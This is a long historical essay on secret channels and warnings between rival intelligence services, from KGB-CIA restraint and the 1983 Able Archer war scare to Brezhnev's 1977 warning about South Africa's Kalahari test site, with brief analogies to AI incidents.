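Intelligence services had a more direct interest in a possible rule against killing or kidnapping each other's officers. In the late 1970s, the KGB planned to have local Islamic radicals kidnap a CIA officer in Beirut. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, cancelled the operation at the last minute because he feared a war of attrition with the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An Extraordinary Link for Archenemies in Spying*.

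Andropov's reasoning resembles the reasoning in the repeated game. One captured officer might have given the KGB some secrets, but the CIA could have seized KGB officers in many cities in return. Using local radicals would have given the KGB some deniability, but Andropov apparently did not think that was enough. His decision does not seem to have depended on any treaty or conversation with the CIA.

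One cancelled plot does not establish a general rule. The KGB got as far as planning the kidnapping, so at least some of its senior officers did not regard CIA officers as off limits. Major General Oleg Kalugin, who devised the plan, was among the retired officers who talked to the Los Angeles Times, partly to put what they saw as their professionalism on record. To show a rule, a historian would want orders to officers in the field, or several plots that both services dropped for the same reason. The historian would also have to set aside officers who worked under diplomatic cover, because a formal treaty gave them immunity. A host government that expelled them instead of jailing them was following written law.

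Any such protection excluded agents, the local people whom officers recruit to steal secrets. Macmillan's *Our Spies Are Dying* describes the arrest of two CIA agents in Moscow in the 1970s. Aleksandr Ogorodnik, who worked at the Soviet foreign ministry, killed himself during interrogation with a poison pill that his CIA officer had supplied. A Soviet court sentenced Anatoly Filatov, a colonel in military intelligence, to death. Moscow treated both men as traitors under its own law. Both services could easily recognise the distinction between a foreign officer and a Soviet citizen, but it left the people most at risk unprotected.

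Restraint also did not oblige either service to protect the other's people from third parties. When militants kidnapped William Buckley, the CIA's station chief in Beirut, in 1984, the CIA asked the KGB for help over a secret line, the Gavrilov channel, and got little. Buckley died in captivity. Kalugin believes that the kidnappers sold the transcripts of his interrogation to Soviet intelligence. Soldiers could also break the pattern. In March 1985, a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an unarmed American officer who was observing a Soviet military site. Nicholson belonged to a military liaison mission, not the CIA, so his killing broke the unwritten rule only if that rule covered everyone who gathered intelligence.

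### Spying as reassurance in 1983

Spies may also make restraint easier by finding out that a rival is not about to attack. The case historians have debated most is Able Archer 83, an exercise that the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) held from 7 to 11 November 1983. Commanders rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war, but NATO was not planning a real attack. Relations were already very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. Moscow also had reason to suspect exercises, because it had used one in 1968 as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia.

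*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) uses archives from the former Soviet bloc to show how much its intelligence services knew. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. Soviet officers also listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. The Soviet bloc could trust this information partly because NATO had not offered it. American planners did send one deliberate signal by keeping President Ronald Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise.

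The Berliner's *Cooling the Cold War* seems to give Rupp too much credit when it introduces an interview with him by suggesting that he arguably prevented a third world war. The intercepted signals and the exercise script agreed with his reports, so Soviet commanders would probably have reached the same conclusion without him.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, gave his handlers a more alarming picture, telling them that fear of the West was mounting in Moscow. He later described an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases. In his account, KGB headquarters thought the countdown to a nuclear first strike might have begun. Such reports could in principle have reassured Moscow indirectly, by persuading Western leaders to act less threateningly. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were so afraid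 of attack that someone should tell them no one intended to attack them. But he did not mention the exercise, and the Americans received Gordievsky's reports only irregularly until he defected in 1985.

American intelligence never settled how serious the danger had been. An estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 a presidential advisory board disagreed, writing that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger", but it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) ends with a section headed "The War Scare Was for Real". Miles objects that its account of the exercise relies heavily on Gordievsky, and that its own author noted that senior Soviet officials knew nothing of Able Archer. Evidence that Soviet leaders really feared war in the early 1980s doesn't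 show that Able Archer nearly started one.

Miles's best evidence that Able Archer did not nearly lead to war is how Soviet leaders behaved. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting after the airliner was lost, but its first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business. The Warsaw Pact's own alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, when a disguised attack would have been most likely. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram in the open archives.

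American records released after Miles wrote make the alert look more serious. Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, report that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany stood on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded, and that the alert included "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". Both accounts may be right, since these records cover what local forces did and Miles's cover what leaders feared. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that obtained many of the documents, finds no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch but ample evidence that the risk of war by miscalculation had grown. Loaded aircraft on alert would raise that risk even if no one in Moscow wanted to use them.

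Much of the remaining evidence is the testimony of retired officers with reputations to protect. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev accused Gordievsky of inventing stories to improve his standing in the West, but Akhromeev, a former senior member of the Soviet General Staff, had his own reasons to deny a panic. Miles relies in part on interviews that Soviet veterans gave in 2007, and the KGB's archives remain largely closed. The Politburo records are harder to dismiss, though Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was governing from his sickbed.

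Spying could also create the alarms it was supposed to dispel. Under Project RYaN, Warsaw Pact services planned to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by watching for signs such as full car parks at government offices, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. Gordievsky recalled that KGB posts had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, which made false alarms more likely. Miles finds that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, that its list of 292 indicators was not finished until 1986, and that many intelligence officers did not take it seriously. Soviet commanders were also sceptical of their new warning satellites. When the satellites indicated a mass launch of American missiles on 26 September 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm as false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once.

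## Secret lines between the CIA and its Russian rivals

While the CIA and the KGB were spying on each other, they also kept a private line of communication, which they called the Gavrilov channel after an eighteenth-century Russian poet. The two services ran it themselves, and used it to communicate secretly rather than to coordinate tacitly. Most of what is known about it comes from retired officers, who may remember its successes better than its failures.

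### Meetings in neutral cities

Accounts differ on when the channel began. The Los Angeles Times, which first disclosed it, dates it to the early 1980s, when the head of the CIA's Soviet division, Burton Gerber, and its counter-intelligence chief, David Blee, met KGB officials in neutral cities such as Vienna. The Moscow Times' *For 20 Years, CIA-KGB Talked Via Back Channels* describes a Vienna meeting in 1976. Gunmen had killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, in December 1975, and the agency's director wanted to know whether the KGB was involved. The CIA officers told the KGB they would not stand for such a killing. The senior KGB man was angry, but one source said his service "remembered the representation". In fact, a Greek terrorist group, November 17, had killed Welch. Both dates may be right if the 1976 meeting was a single protest and regular sessions came later.

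A secure telephone line connected KGB headquarters in Moscow to CIA headquarters in Virginia. The Moscow Times dates it to about 1989, and the Los Angeles Times to earlier in the Cold War. It was meant for arranging meetings at short notice, so the officers still did most of their business in person.

Neither service let an officer attend the meetings alone. Otherwise, a mole inside the CIA could have reported to his KGB handlers with his own agency's permission. Only a handful of senior CIA officials knew about the meetings, partly because President Reagan was publicly calling the Soviet Union an evil empire.

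One of the first major American requests concerned William Buckley, the CIA station chief kidnapped in Beirut in 1984. CIA director William Casey ordered the meeting himself, but the appeal failed. The KGB had cancelled a plot of its own in the same city, which made the subject awkward. If the KGB did buy the transcripts of Buckley's interrogation, it could hardly have shared what it knew without revealing its source.

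Milton Bearden, who later ran the channel for the CIA, says it then went unused for several years, though The Moscow Times describes occasional use. The KGB had convinced itself that the CIA was drugging and kidnapping its officers, and it raised the death of one of them in Peru. In 1988 Rem Krassilnikov, a KGB counter-intelligence chief, proposed to Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief in Moscow, that they revive the line. Downing did not respond, and Krassilnikov thought he suspected a trick. The two services met again in 1989 at the Soviet embassy in Helsinki, where the CIA's head of counter-intelligence left his wallet behind and a carload of KGB officers raced through the city to return it.

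### What the two services settled

Most of the questions the officers are known to have settled were small and factual. The KGB would ask what had happened to a missing officer, and the CIA would reply that he was well, free to move around and in another country. Both sides understood this to mean that he had defected and was living in the United States, so the KGB could stop looking for a kidnapper. In 1991 Leonid Nikitenko, a KGB counter-intelligence chief who had attended the meetings, died suddenly in Brazil, and Moscow suspected murder. The CIA asked its contacts in the Brazilian government and reported that he had died of a heart attack. Leonid Shebarshin, then head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, said he believed the answer and was grateful.

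In such cases the CIA gave up little by answering truthfully, and it would have lost the KGB's trust if it had lied. The two sides also discussed terrorism and drug trafficking. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the CIA sought Soviet cooperation against Saddam Hussein. The results of these broader talks are less clear.

The dates cast doubt on the Los Angeles Times's claim that the channel helped reduce Cold War tensions. Relations improved most between 1985 and 1989, when by Bearden's account the line was hardly working, and the channel became busy only as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Its use was probably more a result of better relations than a cause of them. If the channel did exist by the early 1980s, it was available during the war scare of 1983, yet neither newspaper mentions anyone using it to reassure Moscow.

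The officers did not use their meetings to limit espionage. One source told The Moscow Times that the services discussed reducing operations against each other in 1990, but the KGB and then its successor kept running their best spy inside the CIA, Aldrich Ames, until his arrest in 1994. Ames had begun selling secrets in 1985, which led to the execution of at least ten of the CIA's Soviet agents. The CIA also could not always get help for individuals. In 1991 Robert Gates, soon to become its director, asked the head of the KGB to let Oleg Gordievsky's family leave the country, and the KGB refused.

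After the failed coup of August 1991, the channel grew into an acknowledged relationship, and teams of experts met to discuss drugs and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The KGB's new head, Vadim Bakatin, even gave the Americans the plans for the listening devices the KGB had built into their new Moscow embassy. Veteran officers never forgave him for what they saw as giving away the service's secrets. A spy chief who makes a concession to a rival service may therefore lose his own service's support.

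### What the CIA paid for it

The KGB may also have used its questions about missing officers to check what Ames told it, according to the Los Angeles Times. If Ames reported that a certain colonel had defected and was living in Virginia, the KGB could ask the CIA about him. If the CIA admitted to having him, Moscow had a reason to trust Ames on other matters. The CIA had no good defence, because Ames could have exposed a lie. American and Chinese services that exchanged accounts of an AI accident would run the same risk, since each could compare the other's account with reports from its own spies inside the laboratory.

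The other harm came from the impression the KGB made on Bearden, who headed the CIA's Soviet division from 1989. At a meeting in East Berlin in October 1990, Nikitenko anxiously asked him why so many of the KGB's best officers were defecting. Bearden concluded, well before most of his colleagues, that the KGB was beaten. He told CIA stations abroad that his division had little interest in recruiting more KGB officers, each of whom cost at least $1 million to resettle.

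Many senior colleagues were furious and thought the CIA had missed a chance to collect long-sought secrets. The agency turned away Vasili Mitrokhin, a former KGB archivist, who took his notes on the KGB's files to the British instead. Bearden replied that his critics did not know about Gavrilov and had not seen what he saw. He was right that the KGB was falling apart, but Moscow still had spies in Washington, and the people he considered surplus were the most likely to know about them. The Americans caught one of these spies, Robert Hanssen of the FBI, in 2001 only after buying his file from a former KGB officer.

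### Bolshakov's assurances about Cuba

Twenty years before Gavrilov, a busier channel failed on a far more important question. Georgi Bolshakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer working in Washington as a journalist. He met Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, more than 50 times in 1961 and 1962, according to Centrum Balticum. They carried messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In 1962 Bolshakov and others passed on Khrushchev's assurance that the arms he was shipping to Cuba were defensive. Then American spy planes photographed nuclear missiles there. Robert Kennedy later said it had been "one gigantic fabric of lies", according to Time, though he added that the Americans had also fooled themselves.

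Bolshakov probably did not know about the missiles, which Khrushchev had also concealed from his ambassador in Washington. Robert Kennedy could therefore have been right that Bolshakov was sincere and still have believed a false message. Dozens of friendly meetings made the deception more effective, because they had given the Kennedys a reason to trust what came through Bolshakov. The Kennedys were protected because they also had evidence from a source that Khrushchev did not control.

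A second line caused confusion during the crisis. Alexander Feklisov, the KGB's chief in Washington, discussed a settlement with John Scali, a reporter for ABC television, and American officials took the terms for an offer from Khrushchev. Feklisov later said that Scali had proposed them. Time's description of the episode as "a comedy of errors" seems more accurate than Centrum Balticum's description of it as Kennedy's secret channel to Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy arranged the secret part of the eventual settlement, a trade of missiles, with the Soviet ambassador rather than an intelligence officer.

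### Warnings over Ukraine

In recent years American presidents have used the CIA's line to Moscow mainly to deliver warnings. In November 2021 Biden sent William Burns there to warn Putin and his advisers of the consequences of invading Ukraine. Burns (2024) recalls in *Spycraft and Statecraft* that they were "unmoved and unapologetic", and Russia invaded three months later.

Burns tried again on 14 November 2022, when he met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the SVR, in Ankara. Duvar English's *US, Russian spy chiefs meet in Turkish capital Ankara* reported that Turkey's intelligence agency hosted the meeting. A White House spokesperson told VOA that Burns was "not conducting negotiations of any kind" and was there to convey the consequences of using nuclear weapons. He also planned to raise the cases of Americans held in Russia. The meeting became public within a day. DW's *US and Russian spy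 chiefs hold talks in Ankara* (2022) noted that the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported it first and the White House then confirmed it.

In a conversation that the CIA (2024) later published, Burns said there had been "a genuine risk" of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons that autumn. Russia did not use them, but it is hard to say how much the Ankara meeting contributed. Russian troops had finished withdrawing from the city of Kherson three days before the meeting, so the danger that a rout there would provoke a nuclear strike had probably passed. Xi Jinping had also spoken publicly against nuclear threats that month, and American defence officials had issued their own warnings.

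The following June, the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin led a short mutiny against Russia's military command. Reuters' *Russian spy chief says he spoke to CIA boss* (2023) cites American press reports that Burns telephoned Naryshkin to assure the Kremlin that the United States had played no part. This was a sensible use of a private line, since a frightened government might have blamed Washington and retaliated. But Naryshkin told TASS that the mutiny was only a pretext, and that the two men had spent most of an hour discussing "what to do about Ukraine" (Meduza, 2023). His version suited Moscow, because it implied that the great powers were settling Ukraine's future without Ukraine. There is no public transcript to show which account is right.

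### The duty to warn

American intelligence agencies also have a standing order to warn people in danger, including people in rival countries. Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, applies when an agency acquires credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency must then warn the intended victims or whoever is responsible for protecting them. Officials may waive this duty in some cases, such as when a warning would endanger a source. Russia never agreed to the rule and has no duty to reciprocate, but it has benefited. In December 2017 Putin telephoned Trump to thank him for a CIA tip that had helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg.

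A second warning failed to prevent an attack. On 7 March 2024 the American embassy in Moscow warned that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and advised Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. American officials also warned the Russian authorities privately. On 19 March Putin told the leaders of the FSB, the domestic security service, that such Western statements amounted to blackmail and were meant to frighten Russian society. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow. Islamic State claimed the attack.

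Russian security chiefs later complained that the information had been too general to act on, but The Washington Post reported that the Americans had named Crocus City Hall as a possible target. If so, Russia knew enough to guard the building. But the FSB was not ignoring Islamic State. On the day of the embassy's announcement, it said it had stopped the group from attacking a Moscow synagogue. It may have thought the danger was over once the 48 hours had passed.

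Relations were much worse in 2024 than in 2017, and a government that expects a rival to manipulate it will tend to read a warning as another attempt to do so. The directive would also fit AI incidents poorly. It concerns intentional killing, so it would probably not oblige the CIA to warn Beijing about a malfunctioning AI system.

### Calls and a secret flight

After Trump returned to office, Naryshkin and the new CIA director, John Ratcliffe, spoke by telephone on 11 March 2025. Axios' *CIA director and Russian counterpart speak amid ceasefire push* (2025) cites a source who said the purpose was to establish a line of communication between them. According to the SVR's statement, the two men agreed to keep in regular contact to help reduce confrontation between their countries. The next month Ratcliffe was in Abu Dhabi when the two governments swapped Ksenia Karelina, a Russian-American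 woman jailed in Russia, for a man accused of smuggling electronics to the Russian military. The Brussels Times' *Head of Russian foreign intelligence speaks to American CIA counterpart* describes a call that June as only the second official exchange between the two chiefs.

Ratcliffe flew to Moscow on 25 August 2026, and CBS News' *CIA Director John Ratcliffe on secret trip in Russia* (2026) revealed the visit the same day. Horton, Birnbaum and colleagues, in *Intrigue surrounds CIA director John Ratcliffe’s rare, unannounced visit to Moscow*, used public flight data to trace a military transport plane from near Washington through Latvia to Moscow, where it stayed about eight and a half hours. The Kremlin's spokesman first said he had no information about the plane, but two days later Naryshkin confirmed a "working-level meeting", according to Reuters' *Russia’s foreign spy chief confirms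 he held talks with CIA director* (2026). Washington had also asked Ukraine to suspend strikes on Moscow and some other regions until the delegation left, so a third government knew Americans were coming.

What Ratcliffe said is much less clear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of John Ratcliffe’s Trip to Moscow* (2026) collects five press accounts of his purpose. They variously say he went to press Russia to end a war it was losing, warn it against sharing intelligence with Iran, stress that American forces remained strong, warn it off the Baltic states, or propose a meeting of the three presidents. He may have done several of these. According to The Week (2026), the Kremlin said that reports of a warning about NATO had nothing to do with reality.

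The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the trip may have been aimed partly at Congress, which was considering new sanctions on Russia, and at nervous European allies. The White House must have expected the flight to become public, which would make the visit a public signal as much as a private message. Russian officials would have had to work out which to take seriously.

Putin did not meet Ratcliffe. *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026) cites a report by Agentstvo, an independent Russian outlet, that Putin had cleared time for a meeting but decided against it after hearing what Ratcliffe had come to say. Agentstvo's report rests on one anonymous source. The spy chiefs did not bring the two governments any closer, but if the report is true, they gave Putin a chance to hear the American position and reject it without a public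 quarrel.

### The line to Beijing

No comparable line between the CIA and China's Ministry of State Security is publicly documented, though there is evidence of contact. Burns wrote in January 2024 that the CIA was "quietly strengthening intelligence channels to our counterparts in Beijing" to avoid misunderstandings and accidental collisions. At an event that September, he said he had been to China twice in the past year for this purpose. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said at the same event that he also talked to Chinese counterparts and that both men had pressed them about Chinese goods reaching Russia's arms industry.

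These statements show that the services talked, but Burns did not name the ministry or mention a secure telephone, agreed procedure or list of topics in either of them. Both statements also date from before Ratcliffe took over, and a channel that depends on a director's visits may end when that director leaves.

The CIA has worked closely with China before. From about 1980 it helped run listening stations in western China that tracked Soviet missile tests. Its partner was the Chinese military, though, and the two countries were cooperating against a common enemy rather than managing their own rivalry.

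The United States and China have some of the same business that kept the CIA's line to Russian intelligence in use, including prisoner exchanges. In November 2024 China freed three Americans in an exchange that also released Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer whom an American court had jailed for trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets. The intelligence services would probably have played a large part in such a deal with Russia, but American officials publicly credited diplomacy for this one.

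## Quiet warnings about other countries' nuclear programmes

The CIA warned Russia about terrorist attacks on Russia's own people. Acting on a warning about another country's weapons is harder, because the rival that receives it may have to put pressure on a state it trades with or protects. American records document three occasions when Washington and Moscow talked privately about a third country's nuclear programme. The United States sounded out the Soviet Union about China in 1963, a Soviet intelligence officer asked an American about the same target in 1969, and the Soviet leader told the American president about a South African test site in 1977. All three messages were explicit, so none was tacit coordination, and only the 1969 message came from an intelligence officer.

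### Washington sounds out Khrushchev

On 21 June 1963, President Kennedy and his advisers met to prepare for talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban. China, which was working on a bomb, had refused to support the treaty, and Kennedy asked how his negotiators might handle the subject of China. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the answer in a diary entry published on Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. William Foster, the government's arms control chief, said that with Soviet cooperation the United States could deal with China, if necessary by means of "an accidental drop on their facilities". He presumably meant a bombing, though either superpower would probably have struggled to pass off an attack deep inside China as an accident.

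Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, raised the Chinese programme with Khrushchev in Moscow that July, but Khrushchev would not admit that it worried him. Burr (2001), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, writes that Moscow would put no pressure on China beyond signing the test ban treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

Khrushchev already knew most of what Harriman could tell him about China's nuclear programme, since Soviet engineers had helped start it. Harriman was really proposing a joint policy, and Khrushchev could turn it down by denying that there was a problem. China was still formally a Soviet ally, and its leaders already accused Khrushchev of siding with the Americans, so even if he privately shared Kennedy's fears, he had good reason not to tell an American envoy.

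### Davydov's question

By 1969 China had nuclear weapons and was fighting the Soviet Union along their border. On 2 March Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River, and about 50 Soviet soldiers died. Another bloody clash followed on 13 August, on the border of Xinjiang. Five days later the State Department recorded a conversation between Boris Davydov, a KGB officer under diplomatic cover, and William Stearman, an analyst in the department's intelligence bureau. Davydov asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities.

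Burr leaves open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate China, testing the American reaction to a real plan, or both. Other Soviet officials were making similar remarks. The Soviet military attaché in Tehran said that Moscow "would not hesitate" to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with major forces, and a Soviet official at the United Nations talked of using weapons "larger-than-tactical". The number and spread of these hints suggest a campaign, and Burr describes Soviet use of covert threats to push Beijing into negotiating over the border. Border talks opened that October. Stearman specialised in Vietnam, which made him an odd choice if Moscow wanted an authoritative answer, but that would not have mattered if it meant the threat to spread.

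The danger of an attack may still have been real. Allen Whiting, a China scholar with access to secret intelligence, had just told Kissinger that massive Soviet deployments near the border suggested an early attack. Davydov gave Stearman no facts that would have helped Washington judge whether it was. He had asked about something his own government might do, and the Americans could only watch Soviet forces and listen for more hints. On 21 August the State Department cabled several embassies, asking them to report any similar questions.

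American officials disagreed about what Davydov's question meant. In September the State Department told President Nixon that the question was a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet attack at less than even. Kissinger wrote in the margin of another memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Two members of his staff were more worried that the Soviets might interpret American silence as tacit acceptance of an attack.

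Some American officials saw advantages in a limited war between the Soviet Union and China. William Hyland, a member of Kissinger's staff, wrote that it would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. The State Department's academic consultants disagreed. They feared that a Soviet attack would destabilise Asia and Europe and that Beijing would think the Americans had colluded in it. They advised Washington to "avoid any whiff of collusion", and Elliot Richardson, a senior State Department official, made the same point in a public speech a few days later.

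The United States had gone from suggesting action against China's bomb to publicly distancing itself from such action. Nixon was by then sending friendly messages to Beijing through Pakistan and Romania, and Whiting had argued that fear of the Soviet Union would make China receptive. If Moscow wanted American acquiescence, Davydov asked six years too late. His approach probably gave Washington another reason to talk to the Chinese.

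### August 1977: a test site in the Kalahari

South Africa's white minority government had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no international inspectors visited its pilot uranium enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, if enriched far enough, a bomb. Around the start of August 1977, a Soviet satellite found a second suspicious site at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had drilled two shafts 750 feet deep, according to The Telegraph's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

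On 6 August 1977, a Soviet representative delivered a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warning President Jimmy Carter that South Africa was completing a nuclear weapon and preparing to test it. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) quotes Brezhnev's request for "energetic efforts" to prevent the emergence of a new nuclear state. Britain, France and West Germany received similar messages. The warning rested on intelligence, but it went from one leader to another rather than from the KGB to the CIA.

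Accounts differ on whether Brezhnev revealed his source. Richelson (2006) writes in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* that the message disclosed the satellite's discovery. NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a news agency report from that month relaying The New York Times, says the message named no source. The second account seems more likely, because Brezhnev's letter to the British prime minister, James Callaghan, mentioned only "available information".

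The warning stayed private for two days. On 8 August the Soviet news agency TASS published the charge and accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa. That day Warren Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, told Carter that the United States had "no evidence" of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else in South Africa, but he knew that the Valindaba plant could supply a small weapons programme. The Telegraph suggests that the Americans already had similar satellite pictures and had not told the British. Christopher's memorandum makes that doubtful, unless the Americans had pictures that nobody had studied closely.

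On 10 August 1977, Christopher sent the White House a draft reply to Brezhnev (*Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, 1977). He proposed asking for the site's coordinates, size, layout and exact nature, presumably so that American satellites could look for it, and complaining that Moscow had combined a private message on so serious a matter with a press statement. According to the draft, American diplomats had asked South Africa about the charge and received an absolute assurance that its nuclear programme was peaceful. Carter may have sent something different, but the draft shows that the State Department wanted facts it could check before it accepted the Soviet claim.

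American satellites photographed the site within days. NZPA reports that the pictures showed a testing tower and other structures needed for a nuclear explosion. On 13 August Philip Farley, a State Department official, advised Christopher in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977) that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility. He could not say whether a test was imminent and did not expect to find out soon. He recommended acting anyway, partly because a conference against apartheid would open in Lagos on 22 August and other governments might take the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

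Farley proposed asking South Africa to let American experts inspect the site and giving it only a few days to answer, so that it would have little time to disguise what was there. If it refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it. He noted that South Africa would almost certainly agree only if the site had some innocent purpose. He was also prepared to let South Africa dismantle the site without admitting what it was for, provided that it promised not to test, opened its nuclear plants to inspection and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

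The next day Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, wrote to the French foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud (State Department, *South African Nuclear Test Issue*, 1977). He pointed out that the United States and France were South Africa's main nuclear suppliers. A French consortium had won the contract to build the country's two power reactors. Vance asked France to join in requesting an inspection and suggested adding Canada or the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose findings would look more impartial. South Africa's assurance did not satisfy him, because India had also called its 1974 nuclear test peaceful. He told Guiringaud that Washington was asking Moscow to take no action for a week.

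On 15 August Carter told Brezhnev privately that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report, according to NZPA. Farley had wanted the American ambassador, William Bowdler, to see the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha, on the same day. Bowdler passed on Carter's warning that a nuclear explosion would have "most serious consequences" for relations between the United States and South Africa. On 19 August Vance explained to Botha what evidence had made the Americans suspicious (Vance 1977, *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha*). The Soviet Union, which had no diplomatic relations with South Africa, took no part in these approaches.

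The French protested separately to South Africa and said the evidence came from the United States. The British did not want to mention evidence at all. The State Department replied in a cable to London on 20 August, also titled *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), that British intelligence had already received the American interpretation of the data, which in Washington's view meant that Britain had evidence of its own.

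That day American officials also drafted a speech for Andrew Young, the American ambassador to the United Nations, in the State Department's *Contingency Statement on South African Nuclear Program for Lagos Conference* (1977). The speech threatened to suspend all nuclear cooperation and seek an urgent meeting of the Security Council. The officials proposed to tell Pretoria that Young would deliver it unless South Africa gave the assurances they wanted by Monday. They deliberately left out their intelligence, though they offered an optional sentence about evidence from "national technical means". Before they could send the draft to Bowdler, he reported a cryptic call from Brand Fourie, a senior South African diplomat, who said there was no problem with the three assurances.

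The State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a cable sent to Tokyo on 22 August, records that Washington had asked South Africa to promise that it neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that no nuclear test would take place in South Africa. Christopher's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records that he called in the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the same day and passed on all of these promises except the one about the Kalahari. He may have thought it pointless to repeat a denial that both governments' photographs contradicted. Dobrynin called the assurances a first step in the right direction.

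Carter discussed the site at a press conference the next day. The South African Embassy in the US (1977) reported home that he had called on South Africa to put its nuclear programme under international safeguards. On 26 August the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) told its embassies that the country did not intend to develop a nuclear weapon and that the Kalahari site was not for testing explosives.

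### What the warning achieved

South Africa did not carry out a nuclear test at the Kalahari site, but it may not have been close to doing so. According to the cable to Tokyo, American information did not suggest an imminent test. The intelligence agencies were unsure whether South Africa had enough nuclear material for a test. They assumed it could test within weeks because they needed a working assumption to judge what its leaders might do.

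Zbigniew Brzezinski (1977), Carter's national security adviser, summarised their 18 August assessment for him in *Information Items*. The analysts thought South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, might briefly postpone a test if he expected a major change in American policy or feared disrupting the negotiations over Namibia. But they could foresee no circumstances that would end the weapons programme, and no credible Western threat that would prevent a test once South Africa had decided on one. They were right about the programme. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s and had been working on a seventh when his government decided to destroy them.

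It is also uncertain whether South Africa kept its promise never to test. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic. According to the National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016), a CIA-sponsored panel of scientists concluded that it was probably a nuclear test. A White House panel thought this unlikely, but a senior intelligence official dismissed the White House study as a "whitewash". Many American officials initially suspected South Africa, but nobody has proved that the flash came from a bomb or who was responsible.

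Carter had aimed only at preventing a test. According to a National Security Archive account quoted in Pierce (2023), *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew*, Carter wrote on a memorandum that the South Africans could lie about their plans if they had to: "Let them save face". Brzezinski rejected a demand to dismantle the site as "too much to ask". This made it easier for South Africa to give way, but it left the site standing and the enrichment plant running.

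In a memorandum to Carter on 22 August, also titled *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), the State Department warned that the United States might become the "unilateral guarantor" of a country that could explode a bomb at very short notice. Washington could also face "charges of complicity" for privately accepting promises it did not believe. Other governments might conclude that they too could build a test site, or even a bomb, as long as they did not explode one.

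The United States tried to get further commitments from South Africa afterwards. *South Africa* (Brzezinski, 1977), dated 6 September, set out a plan that Carter had approved. The Americans would press South Africa to commit immediately to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and open Valindaba to inspectors, and would keep watching the Kalahari site. In return they would supply low-enriched fuel for the French reactors. They would withhold highly enriched uranium, which could be used in a weapon, until South Africa had shown solid evidence of cooperation. The plan had little lasting effect, and South Africa went on to build six bombs.

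### When a warning is worth sending

Brezhnev's warning was useful mainly because Carter did not have to trust him. It described a fixed site in the Kalahari, which American satellites could photograph within days. Once the Americans had their own pictures, they could show them to France and Britain without asking either to rely on Soviet intelligence. The 2024 warning about Crocus City Hall was much harder to verify, because the Russians could not photograph a plot, even if they had the name of the building.

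Moscow could also withhold its own photographs, which limited what the warning revealed about its satellites. But a government that warns a rival reveals at least that it was able to find out. In this case, an American intelligence official told The New York Times that the Soviet Union seemed to have improved its satellite cameras, using new ones from the Zeiss works in East Germany.

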